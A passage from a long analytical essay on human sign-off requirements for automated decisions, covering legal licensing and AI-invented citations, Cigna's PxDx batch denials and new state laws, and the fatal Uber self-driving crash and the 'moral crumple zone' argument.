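But the law does favour Garfield over a rival with no lawyers. The Court of Appeal confirmed that people who represent themselves cannot hand the conduct of their case to an unauthorised third party. A software company therefore cannot run a customer's litigation without authorised lawyers, but a handful is enough. The statute guarantees some jobs for solicitors in each such company, but it doesn't require their number to rise in proportion to the cases.

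### American experiments with the licence

American states have loosened different parts of lawyers' monopoly. Since January 2021 Arizona has let people who are not lawyers own law firms, which nearly all other states forbid. The accounting firm KPMG obtained a licence there in 2025. A lawyer must still oversee each firm's compliance, so the change mostly affects who employs the lawyers and takes the profit. But it also affects a lawyer's power to refuse to sign. A partner who refuses can argue with colleagues who hold the same licence and face the same discipline, whereas an employee of an investor-owned firm may have to argue with a manager who does neither. Arizona also licenses legal paraprofessionals, who may advise clients and appear in court in some fields without a lawyer's supervision.

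Utah went further in 2020, when its Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, separate from the state's later scheme for AI. Approved companies could use trained non-lawyers or software to do work that would otherwise be unauthorised practice of law. The court later tightened the entry rules, and fewer companies took part. Lawyers kept their monopoly over most legal work in the state, and the sandbox came to focus mainly on people who could not afford a lawyer.

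A charity called Upsolve is challenging New York's licensing rule on free-speech grounds. It wanted to train volunteers without law degrees to advise poor New Yorkers on a one-page form for answering debt-collection lawsuits, which many defendants never answer and so lose by default. The advice would have been unauthorised practice of law, so Upsolve sued the state's attorney general in 2022, and a federal judge blocked the state from prosecuting the volunteers. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the region set that order aside. It agreed that the advice was speech, but held that the licensing rule did not single out speech for its content. The state therefore faced an easier test than the one the judge had applied, and the appeals court sent the case back to him to reconsider.

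Upsolve did not ask to let software give the advice, but its argument would help chatbot companies if it succeeded, because a chatbot's advice is also words. For now, the licensing rules do little to stop people from asking chatbots about their own legal problems. The Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer", of making deceptive claims about the product's quality, and the company agreed to pay $193,000.

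### Invented citations

Language models sometimes make up court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or suspected such material. It had passed 700 entries by the end of 2025, most of them from that year, and has kept growing. The count does not show how often this happens, because it leaves out inventions that nobody caught and rises as judges and opponents learn to look. Many entries also concern people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose.

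Fines for lawyers have mostly been modest. In the first widely reported case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 in 2023. A California appeal court imposed a $10,000 fine in 2025, and the same year two large firms had to pay about $31,000 towards their opponent's costs. Judges can also remove lawyers from the case or refer them to the bar, which can hurt more than the fine.

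The cases show that lawyers sometimes sign filings they have not checked. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT but was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases it cited. In Mississippi in 2026, two out-of-state lawyers on opposite sides of a fee dispute both submitted invented cases. Lat (2026), in *Judicial Notice (06.14.26)*, reports that the judge fined them $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from her district for two years. The two Mississippi lawyers who had sponsored their admission and signed the filings without reviewing them were fined $1,000 each and removed from the case.

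In both cases, a rule about who may practise in the court required a second signature from a locally admitted lawyer, but that signature added no check.

A rough calculation helps explain why a lawyer might not check the citations in a brief. Suppose checking takes three hours of the lawyer's time, worth $900, and the fine for an invented case is $2,500. On money alone, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the brief contains a false citation and someone notices it exceeds 36 percent. Lawyers have other reasons to check, including their reputation and their clients. But a lawyer who has signed many clean drafts from a good program will put the chance much lower, and the incentive to check weakens as the software improves. The threat of punishment determines who is held responsible for an error, but it doesn't ensure that anyone read the brief.

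Large firms have this problem too. Legal Cheek reports that in 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had to acknowledge AI errors in a court filing. A year earlier, English judges dealt with the same problem in two joined cases. They held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and they raised concerns about the training and supervision of the lawyers involved, according to Mondaq's *Ayinde v Haringey*.

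A California law signed on 30 September 2026 tries to make lawyers do the reading themselves. From January 2027, they must personally verify every citation in a court filing and may not delegate the practice of law to AI, according to Medeiros and Ross in *AI in Litigation*. Like a staffing rule, this preserves some human work for each filing. But a program can already check in seconds whether a case exists, so lawyers will soon ask why they must do it personally. Opponents and courts will also find it hard to tell whether a lawyer did the check personally.

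### How much work the signature protects

Set against the tasks that fill a lawyer's day, the reserved area is narrow.

| Task | England and Wales | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking for a client in court | Reserved, with limited exceptions | Reserved, with limited exceptions |
| Starting a claim and serving documents | Reserved, but staff may do it for a solicitor | A lawyer signs, and staff may prepare the papers |
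| Advising on a client's problem | Mostly open to anyone | Reserved against outsiders, but staff may help under a lawyer |
| Drafting contracts and letters | Open, apart from some property and probate papers | Often reserved against outsiders, but clients may draft their own |
| Research and document review | Open | Open to staff and software under a lawyer |

The last two rows cover much of what junior lawyers do. No rule requires a human to do that work, but a licensed person must take responsibility for the result when it reaches a client or a court.

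The effect of a signature rule on the number of lawyers depends on how closely the signer must check the work. Suppose a routine claim takes a lawyer ten hours, and software reduces this to a one-hour check. If a lawyer must check every claim, each can handle ten times as many. If checking one claim in ten is enough, the average falls to six minutes per claim and each lawyer can handle a hundred times as many, before allowing for hearings and difficult cases. So the choice between California's approach and the sampling that English judges accept for routine work could matter more to lawyers' jobs than how many kinds of work are on the reserved list.

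Hiring figures do not yet show a fall among new lawyers. About 93 percent of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had found work within ten months, a record, according to NALP, an association that tracks graduate employment. Large firms choose most of their recruits one or two years before they start, however, so that figure reflects decisions made when the software was much weaker. The visible cuts have fallen on staff without a practising licence. In late 2025 Clifford Chance, a large London firm, cut about a tenth of its business services staff there, and early in 2026 Baker McKenzie announced 600 to 1,000 job losses in similar roles around the world. Both firms cited AI among their reasons, but they are only two firms, and managers may find AI a more flattering explanation than falling demand. The cuts are still consistent with the expected effect of a sign-off mandate, which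 would not protect the roughly two in five Americans in legal occupations who hold no licence.

Many lawyers believe that liability will protect the rest. Clients want someone insured whom they can sue, courts want someone they can punish, and carefully checking a long contract may take nearly as long as writing it. If cheaper legal work also leads people to bring claims they would once have dropped, as Taquidir might have, demand for signers could grow. The argument is good for experienced lawyers, because clients who pay for their signature are paying for their judgment, but it is weaker for juniors, because a partner can answer for a matter without three associates underneath. Firms will still need new partners one day, but each can hope to hire them from a competitor that paid to train them.

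Liability doesn't help a lawyer bargain either. A lawyer who refuses alone to sign loses the client to another lawyer, and one who wants to leave a case already under way may need the judge's permission. Lawyers have won concessions by refusing together. In 2022 criminal barristers in England and Wales stopped taking legally aided cases, and they ended the action that October after the government extended a 15 percent rise in fees to most existing cases. They could do this because trials cannot proceed without advocates and few other people may appear in the higher courts. American lawyers in private practice risk breaking antitrust law if they do the same. When about a hundred of them in Washington, D.C., refused court-appointed work in 1983, the city raised their pay within weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled the boycott illegal price-fixing.

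## Insurance denials: doctors who approve decisions in bulk

English solicitors may check a sample of routine files, but in many American states a health insurer's doctor must review each claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, built a system that let its doctors approve such refusals in batches. This is one of the best-documented examples of rubber-stamping, which means approving a machine's output without the time, information or authority to reach a different decision.

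### How PxDx matched and batched claims

American health plans pay only for care that is "medically necessary", and the insurer usually decides whether a treatment qualifies. Refusing a claim used to be slow. According to a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a nurse screened the claim, a company doctor known as a medical director reviewed it, and the process could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for a cheap test cost the insurer less than refusing it.

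Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna hired in 2010 to find savings, removed most of that cost. His team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for each illness. Software compared the procedure and diagnosis on each claim with this list, which Cigna called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). Cigna could pay matching claims automatically. The software sent the others to a medical director as proposed denials, and the director signed off on them electronically in batches.

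Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's medical directors never opened the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds. Two others complained that the claims didn't even include the patient's race and gender. Cigna's internal documents showed that its doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Three doctors signed most of these denials: Cheryl Dopke (121,000), Richard Capek (more than 80,000) and Paul Rossi (more than 63,000). Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

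In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another. It says directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic claim information, and approved the denial if they agreed with it. That list does not include the patient's medical record either, so the two accounts differ more about how long the doctors looked than about what they looked at.

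The company also says that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests and that nobody goes without care because of it, since the review happens after treatment. Muney argues that it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He has a point about the easy cases, because if a plan plainly excludes a test for a diagnosis, a doctor who spends ten minutes on the claim will usually reach the same answer as the list.

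Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill in a letter signed by Dopke, one of its doctors. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

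### How review time sets the number of doctors

The number of reviewers an insurer needs is the number of decisions multiplied by the time each one takes, divided by the hours each reviewer works. Suppose an insurer makes one million decisions a month and a full-time doctor works 160 hours.

| Time spent on each decision | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 1,040 |
| 1 minute | about 104 |
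| 10 seconds | about 17 |
| 1.2 seconds | about 2 |

Every row satisfies a rule that requires only a licensed doctor's approval. Under such a rule, the employer can decide whether there are two jobs or a thousand.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time over two months. At ten minutes each, they would have taken 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 156 doctors over the same two months. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors, and he called that inefficient.

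Requiring a review that takes time can also protect patients by making small refusals unprofitable, even when the reviewer never disagrees with the software. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, less than the few hundred dollars that an individually reviewed denial could cost. Cigna added the test, though by that estimate the refusals would save money only without individual review.

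Fast review also weakens the reviewers' bargaining power. If Dopke had stopped signing, her colleagues could have handled her roughly 60,000 claims a month in about 20 hours. At ten minutes a claim, the same work would have needed more than 60 doctors. If all the medical directors had stopped signing together, they might have had some leverage, because an insurer that cannot lawfully deny a claim must pay it or miss state deadlines for settling claims. But a company that needs only two or three signers can easily replace them.

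Appeals correct few of the mistakes. One Cigna document estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. According to PBS News Hour, customers of insurers that report to the federal government appealed only about 0.2 percent of more than 49 million denials in 2021. But ProPublica reported that a congressional committee that questioned Cigna in 2023 noted that about 80 percent of appealed refusals of advance approval in its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older Americans, were reversed. If PxDx appeals succeeded as often, and 5 percent of patients appealed, 96 percent of the refusals would still stand. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how many of the other refusals were wrong.

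### The lawsuit against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 under ERISA, the federal law that governs employers' benefit plans, and California's law against unfair business practices. California already allowed only a licensed physician or other competent clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the patients argued that PxDx had made those decisions instead.

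Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss on 31 March 2025. The plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because directors controlled PxDx. Drozd wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He let the patients argue that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plan in their interest, and let some of them also pursue the California claim.

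The ruling came at a stage when a judge mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' account of the facts is true and asks whether it would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors behaved as the patients say. In this passage the judge was interpreting a promise in a contract, not a licensing statute, and Cigna could reword that promise for future customers unless a statute forbids it.

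Drozd also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because, according to Courthouse News, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. A patient can therefore be entitled to have a doctor decide an insurance claim without being entitled to payment.

Three of the six named patients could not challenge PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) relied on a declaration by Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence of it. Patients in this position depend on the insurer to tell them how it decided.

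The plaintiffs decided not to amend their complaint. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. A similar suit over PxDx, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut, and the parties have agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for both cases.

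### Whether a careful reviewer would add anything

Suppose that insurers did give doctors ten minutes for each claim. The reviewers would improve the results only if they caught more of the software's mistakes than they introduced. If the software is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a fraction *w* of its correct decisions, the change in accuracy is

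(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*.

If the software is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than about 2.6 percent of its correct decisions. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, that limit drops to about 0.5 percent. A doctor who signs everything catches no errors and overturns no correct decisions, so accuracy stays the same.

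Experiments suggest that people often fail this test. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that the losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two helped when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding standard, and the combination still usually beat the person working without AI. But once unaided software is a real option, a legislator who defends a sign-off mandate on safety grounds has to make that comparison.

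Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, explains part of the loss. In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians each looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans both with and without AI help. Their accuracy rose from about 87 percent without AI to about 96 percent with it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites the experiment's finding that automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors clinicians made with AI. Errors due to automation bias therefore affected fewer than 2 percent of readings, far fewer than the AI helped clinicians avoid.

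Trials with language models support the same conclusion. In one by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in late 2024, 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases, and those who could use GPT-4 scored barely higher than those who used ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it left much of its help unused. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for the opposite failure, following bad advice. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on some cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

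Both trials used written cases and older models than hospitals could buy in 2026. Neither tested insurance reviewers, who, unlike the trial participants, usually see only the claims that the software proposes to refuse. Wrongly overturning a refusal costs the insurer a few hundred dollars, while wrongly confirming one may leave a sick person with a bill or, where the insurer must approve treatment in advance, without the treatment. A state might reasonably accept a system that is less accurate overall if it wrongly refuses fewer claims.

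The law rarely requires evidence that reviewers can do the job. In 2022, the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that they relied on people being able to oversee the software, though research suggested people mostly could not. He concluded that such policies make flawed systems look legitimate and let agencies avoid blame for the harm. Green wanted agencies to show in advance that their proposed oversight works. A similar rule for insurers would require Cigna to prove that a medical director can catch the list's mistakes from the information on the screen.

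Like lawyers checking citations, doctors have less reason to read every file as the software improves. A regulator cannot infer much from agreement between doctors and software, because it can result from either good software or inattentive doctors. The company behind Utah's AI prescription renewals cites such agreement in its program's favour.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, explicitly applies the state's old rule to software. An insurer's program may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and the clinician who decides must be competent in the medical issue. The software must take the patient's own history into account, and regulators may inspect it. The Act covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its program isn't AI. But it sets no minimum time for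 the clinician's decision. The old rule also required a clinician to decide, and the dispute over PxDx is about whether a signature met that requirement.

*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) summarises several state laws passed in 2026 on insurers' use of AI. Georgia lets AI take part in decisions but requires a licensed provider to review and approve each refusal. Washington requires a licensed or qualified professional to make any refusal, and requires insurers to report how many requests they refused with AI's help. Utah requires the professional to use independent medical judgment that AI does not dictate. Alabama requires insurers to base decisions on the patient's own circumstances and to certify each year that their AI meets certain standards.

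Indiana's requirement is more concrete. Insurers there may not rely on AI alone to downcode a claim, or pay for a cheaper service than the doctor billed, unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record. Maryland instead requires insurers to report every quarter how many refusals they issued, for what kind of service, and whether software was involved. Its insurance commissioner may investigate a significant rise in refusals.

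Much of this legislation would not have applied to PxDx. The Alabama, Utah and Washington laws concern prior authorization, the insurer's approval before treatment, while Cigna used PxDx on claims for treatment patients had already received. Some of the laws apply only to AI, and Cigna says PxDx isn't AI. State insurance laws also generally cannot regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans who get insurance through work. Cigna often only administers these plans.

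The Doctors Not AI Act, which Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced on 1 September 2026, could close that last gap. According to *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, a brief AI-generated summary by Skeete, the bill would require a licensed professional to personally decide any denial that involves medical judgment. That professional would have to evaluate the patient independently and could not presume that the AI's output was valid. Insurers would have to disclose the software's role and the reviewer's credentials in the denial notice. The bill would require more of reviewers than most state laws do, but Congress had not passed it by early October.

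### AB 1979 and the doctor's freedom to disagree

California's AB 1979 prohibits clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices from letting AI perform on its own any clinical function that the law reserves to licensed people. They also may not let AI direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function. The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It does not cover insurers, so it would not change how a medical director handles a claim.

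Law firms describe the law's central duty differently. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) says clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's ability to exercise independent judgment when AI informs care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the duty as making sure that the clinician actually exercises that judgment. If Sheppard is right, a clinic complies when its doctors could have disagreed with the software, even if they approved its output without reading the file. Medical boards can discipline physicians who break the law, but only if they learn of the violation.

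Doctors can freely disagree with an AI system only if their employers can't punish them for it. A companion bill, AB 2575, would have stopped employers from retaliating against clinicians for declining to follow one. It would also have barred companies that build or use such systems from escaping liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden the output. The governor vetoed it, objecting to its standard of proof and saying that the state labor commissioner, who would have handled the complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge them. Clinicians in California therefore have a duty to use their own judgment but lack the job protection the bill would have given them.

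### Detecting a one-second review

| Law or bill | What the human must do | What could expose a one-second review |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Decide whether care is necessary | An inspection, if the regulator asks for time logs |
| Georgia SB 544 | Review and approve each refusal | An investigation after a complaint |
| Washington SB 5395 | Make the refusal | The reported number of AI-aided refusals, if compared with staffing |
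| Utah SB 319 | Use independent medical judgment | An investigation after a complaint |
| Alabama SB 63 | No minimum review in the law's main duties | Little, because insurers certify themselves |
| Indiana HB 1271 | Review the medical record before an AI-based downcoding | A log showing that nobody opened the record |
| Maryland HB 1563 | No added review, only reporting | A sudden rise in refusals |
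| Doctors Not AI Act (bill) | Evaluate the patient independently | Denial notices, if they let patients identify the reviewer |
| California AB 1979 | Keep the ability to disagree (clinics only) | A complaint to a medical board |

Indiana's law comes closest to catching bulk approvals, because opening a record leaves a trace and Cigna's doctors reportedly opened none. Maryland's law could have caught the introduction of PxDx for a popular test, since 17,800 new refusals a year would be hard to miss, but it would not catch a system that had refused claims at the same rate for a decade. Maryland regulators could calculate the average review time if they also knew how many hours doctors spent on the refusals. Insurers may already have much of that information. Cigna tracked its directors' output, and reporters worked from those records, but the public learned the average review time only because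 someone leaked them.

Europe's AI Act has a stricter aim: the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override it. Bauer notes that regulators can observe procedures, such as training and appointments, but cannot easily observe whether overseers have that ability.

A minimum review time would be easier to enforce and would protect jobs directly. It would not guarantee attention, because a doctor can leave a file open for ten minutes and think about something else. During the American foreclosure crisis, bank employees signed thousands of sworn statements without reading them.

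California's SB 947, a 2026 employment law, suggests a better approach. Employers may not discipline or dismiss someone based on software's output alone, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files or work product. If insurers had to do the same, a medical director would need to cite something in the patient's record that the software had not supplied. Language models can also write such citations, so a regulator would still have to check that the doctor had found the evidence.

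Regulators could also test the reviewers, as American airport authorities do when they insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. A state could plant 20 plainly wrong refusals in a director's queue each year. Someone who signs batches unread would approve all 20, while a reviewer who catches half of such errors would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. No state in the table requires such a test. To pass it, an insurer would need many more than two doctors, unless it bought a second program to find the planted errors for them.

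## The Uber crash in Tempe: the human as the person who takes the blame

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Like Cigna's medical directors, she was supposed to overrule the software's bad decisions. Prosecutors later charged her but not Uber.

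### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators used the car's sensor records and video from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
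|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other" and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
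| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Lost control of the car to the driver | Turned the wheel left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that one person was walking steadily across the road.

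Uber's settings then kept the car from braking hard. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software had to wait one second, without warning the driver, while it checked the hazard or the driver took over. If braking within the limit could not prevent the crash after the wait, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking harder would have softened the impact. In Tempe the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

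Volvo's own emergency braking was off because it shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console. A television show streamed on her account throughout the trip. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Her lawyers said she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on another phone, according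 to Newsday (2023).

Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both tasks to one person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people (Fortune, 2019). Uber also filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. The few checks it made in the ten months to February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

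### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a possible conflict of interest (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and, according to Jones Day (2019), did not explain why. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona (Meyer, 2019).

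Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez's one job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer answered that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

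The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their inattention, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Under its own rules, the agency does not assign legal blame, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, but newspapers and the public could easily read "probable cause" as a verdict on Vasquez.

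### Elish's argument

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, wrote about the crash while Vasquez was still waiting to learn whether prosecutors would charge her. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the nearest operator. Elish thinks designers may create moral crumple zones by accident as well as on purpose.

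Her nuclear example is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The plant shut itself down as planned, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor, and the operators concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted.

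Newspapers mostly blamed human error. The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but they acted on wrong information, and managers had known about the pipe trouble for weeks.

In June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer handed more control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. For much of the fall, pushing the nose down would have saved the plane. But the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning came back. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Work in Progress, 2017) attributes the disaster to how the pilots and machines interacted, which turned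 a fairly minor problem into a catastrophe.

Elish points out that an American aviation rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although computers now do most of the flying. An autopilot also counts as working correctly in safety certification if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that definition, a pilot who cannot cope with a sudden handover counts as the only part of the system that failed.

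Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. In the 1980s a software fault caused it to give patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the public learned of the overdoses, nearly two years after the first one. Elish expects operators to take more of the blame when an accident makes news at once and they could see that something was wrong.

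### Blame and carelessness

Vasquez could have done more than the operators at Three Mile Island. She had a clear view and a working brake, and watching television while driving is illegal in Arizona. Elish had left open what Vasquez was looking at, but the later evidence makes Vasquez a poor example of an innocent operator.

But Uber's mistakes do not disappear because Vasquez was careless. A test for misplaced blame has to ask who else could have prevented the harm, and at what cost. American courts often use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which someone is negligent if

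*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Uber had already installed the cameras, so watching more of the footage would have cost little, and it knew that some drivers used their phones. On this test Uber was careless too, and Vasquez was the only one prosecutors charged.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that requiring people to supervise systems they can't supervise amounts to requiring them to break the law. He cites a 2016 experiment in which everyone followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and a marked exit was available. Checking can also be impossible in principle. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors can't, doctors can't verify its output however hard they try, and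 *B*, the burden of precaution, is effectively infinite. Htin would hold a company negligent if it put a person in charge of such a system without designing the job around human limits and training the person for the system's failures.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, want the law to consider what a supervisor can change. They model an AI system as a program that sometimes consults a person, and count a consultation as real only if the person's answer could lead to different results. Someone who can only stop the program is doing what they call trivial monitoring. A doctor who may approve a denial but not rewrite it is in that position. A safety driver can do somewhat more, by taking over, but cannot change how the software detects what is on the road or when it brakes.

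### Who pays

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, but Uber paid Herzberg's family. Employers generally have to pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, and injured people usually sue whoever has money or insurance. A signer's personal risk is often prosecution, a lost licence or a ruined reputation.

In malpractice cases, courts judge professionals by what a competent member of the same profession would have done. A doctor who fails to supervise a trainee properly can be liable for the patient's injury, and the duty to check software is developing along similar lines. *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in a 2026 statement that AI is a tool with no legal personality, that its user remains liable and that the law needs no reform. A professional may be negligent for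 choosing an unsuitable model or failing to check its output. The statement isn't binding, but insurers and judges can use it to see how senior lawyers read the existing law.

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the manufacturer instead. American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product. They also usually let the maker of a prescription drug or medical device warn the doctor rather than the patient, which can leave the doctor responsible for a risk the maker disclosed.

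The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in the patient's favour. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain, courts must presume the causal link, but only if the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the maker can rebut the presumption. Htin describes the rule without these limits.

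Under another article of the directive, which matters more to signers, the maker's liability to the victim does not shrink when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a hospital's software and its radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient can claim the full loss from the software's maker, which can then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows it. Signers in Europe will therefore do less to protect makers from liability, at least in cases of physical injury. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it gives little help to a client who loses money through bad legal advice.

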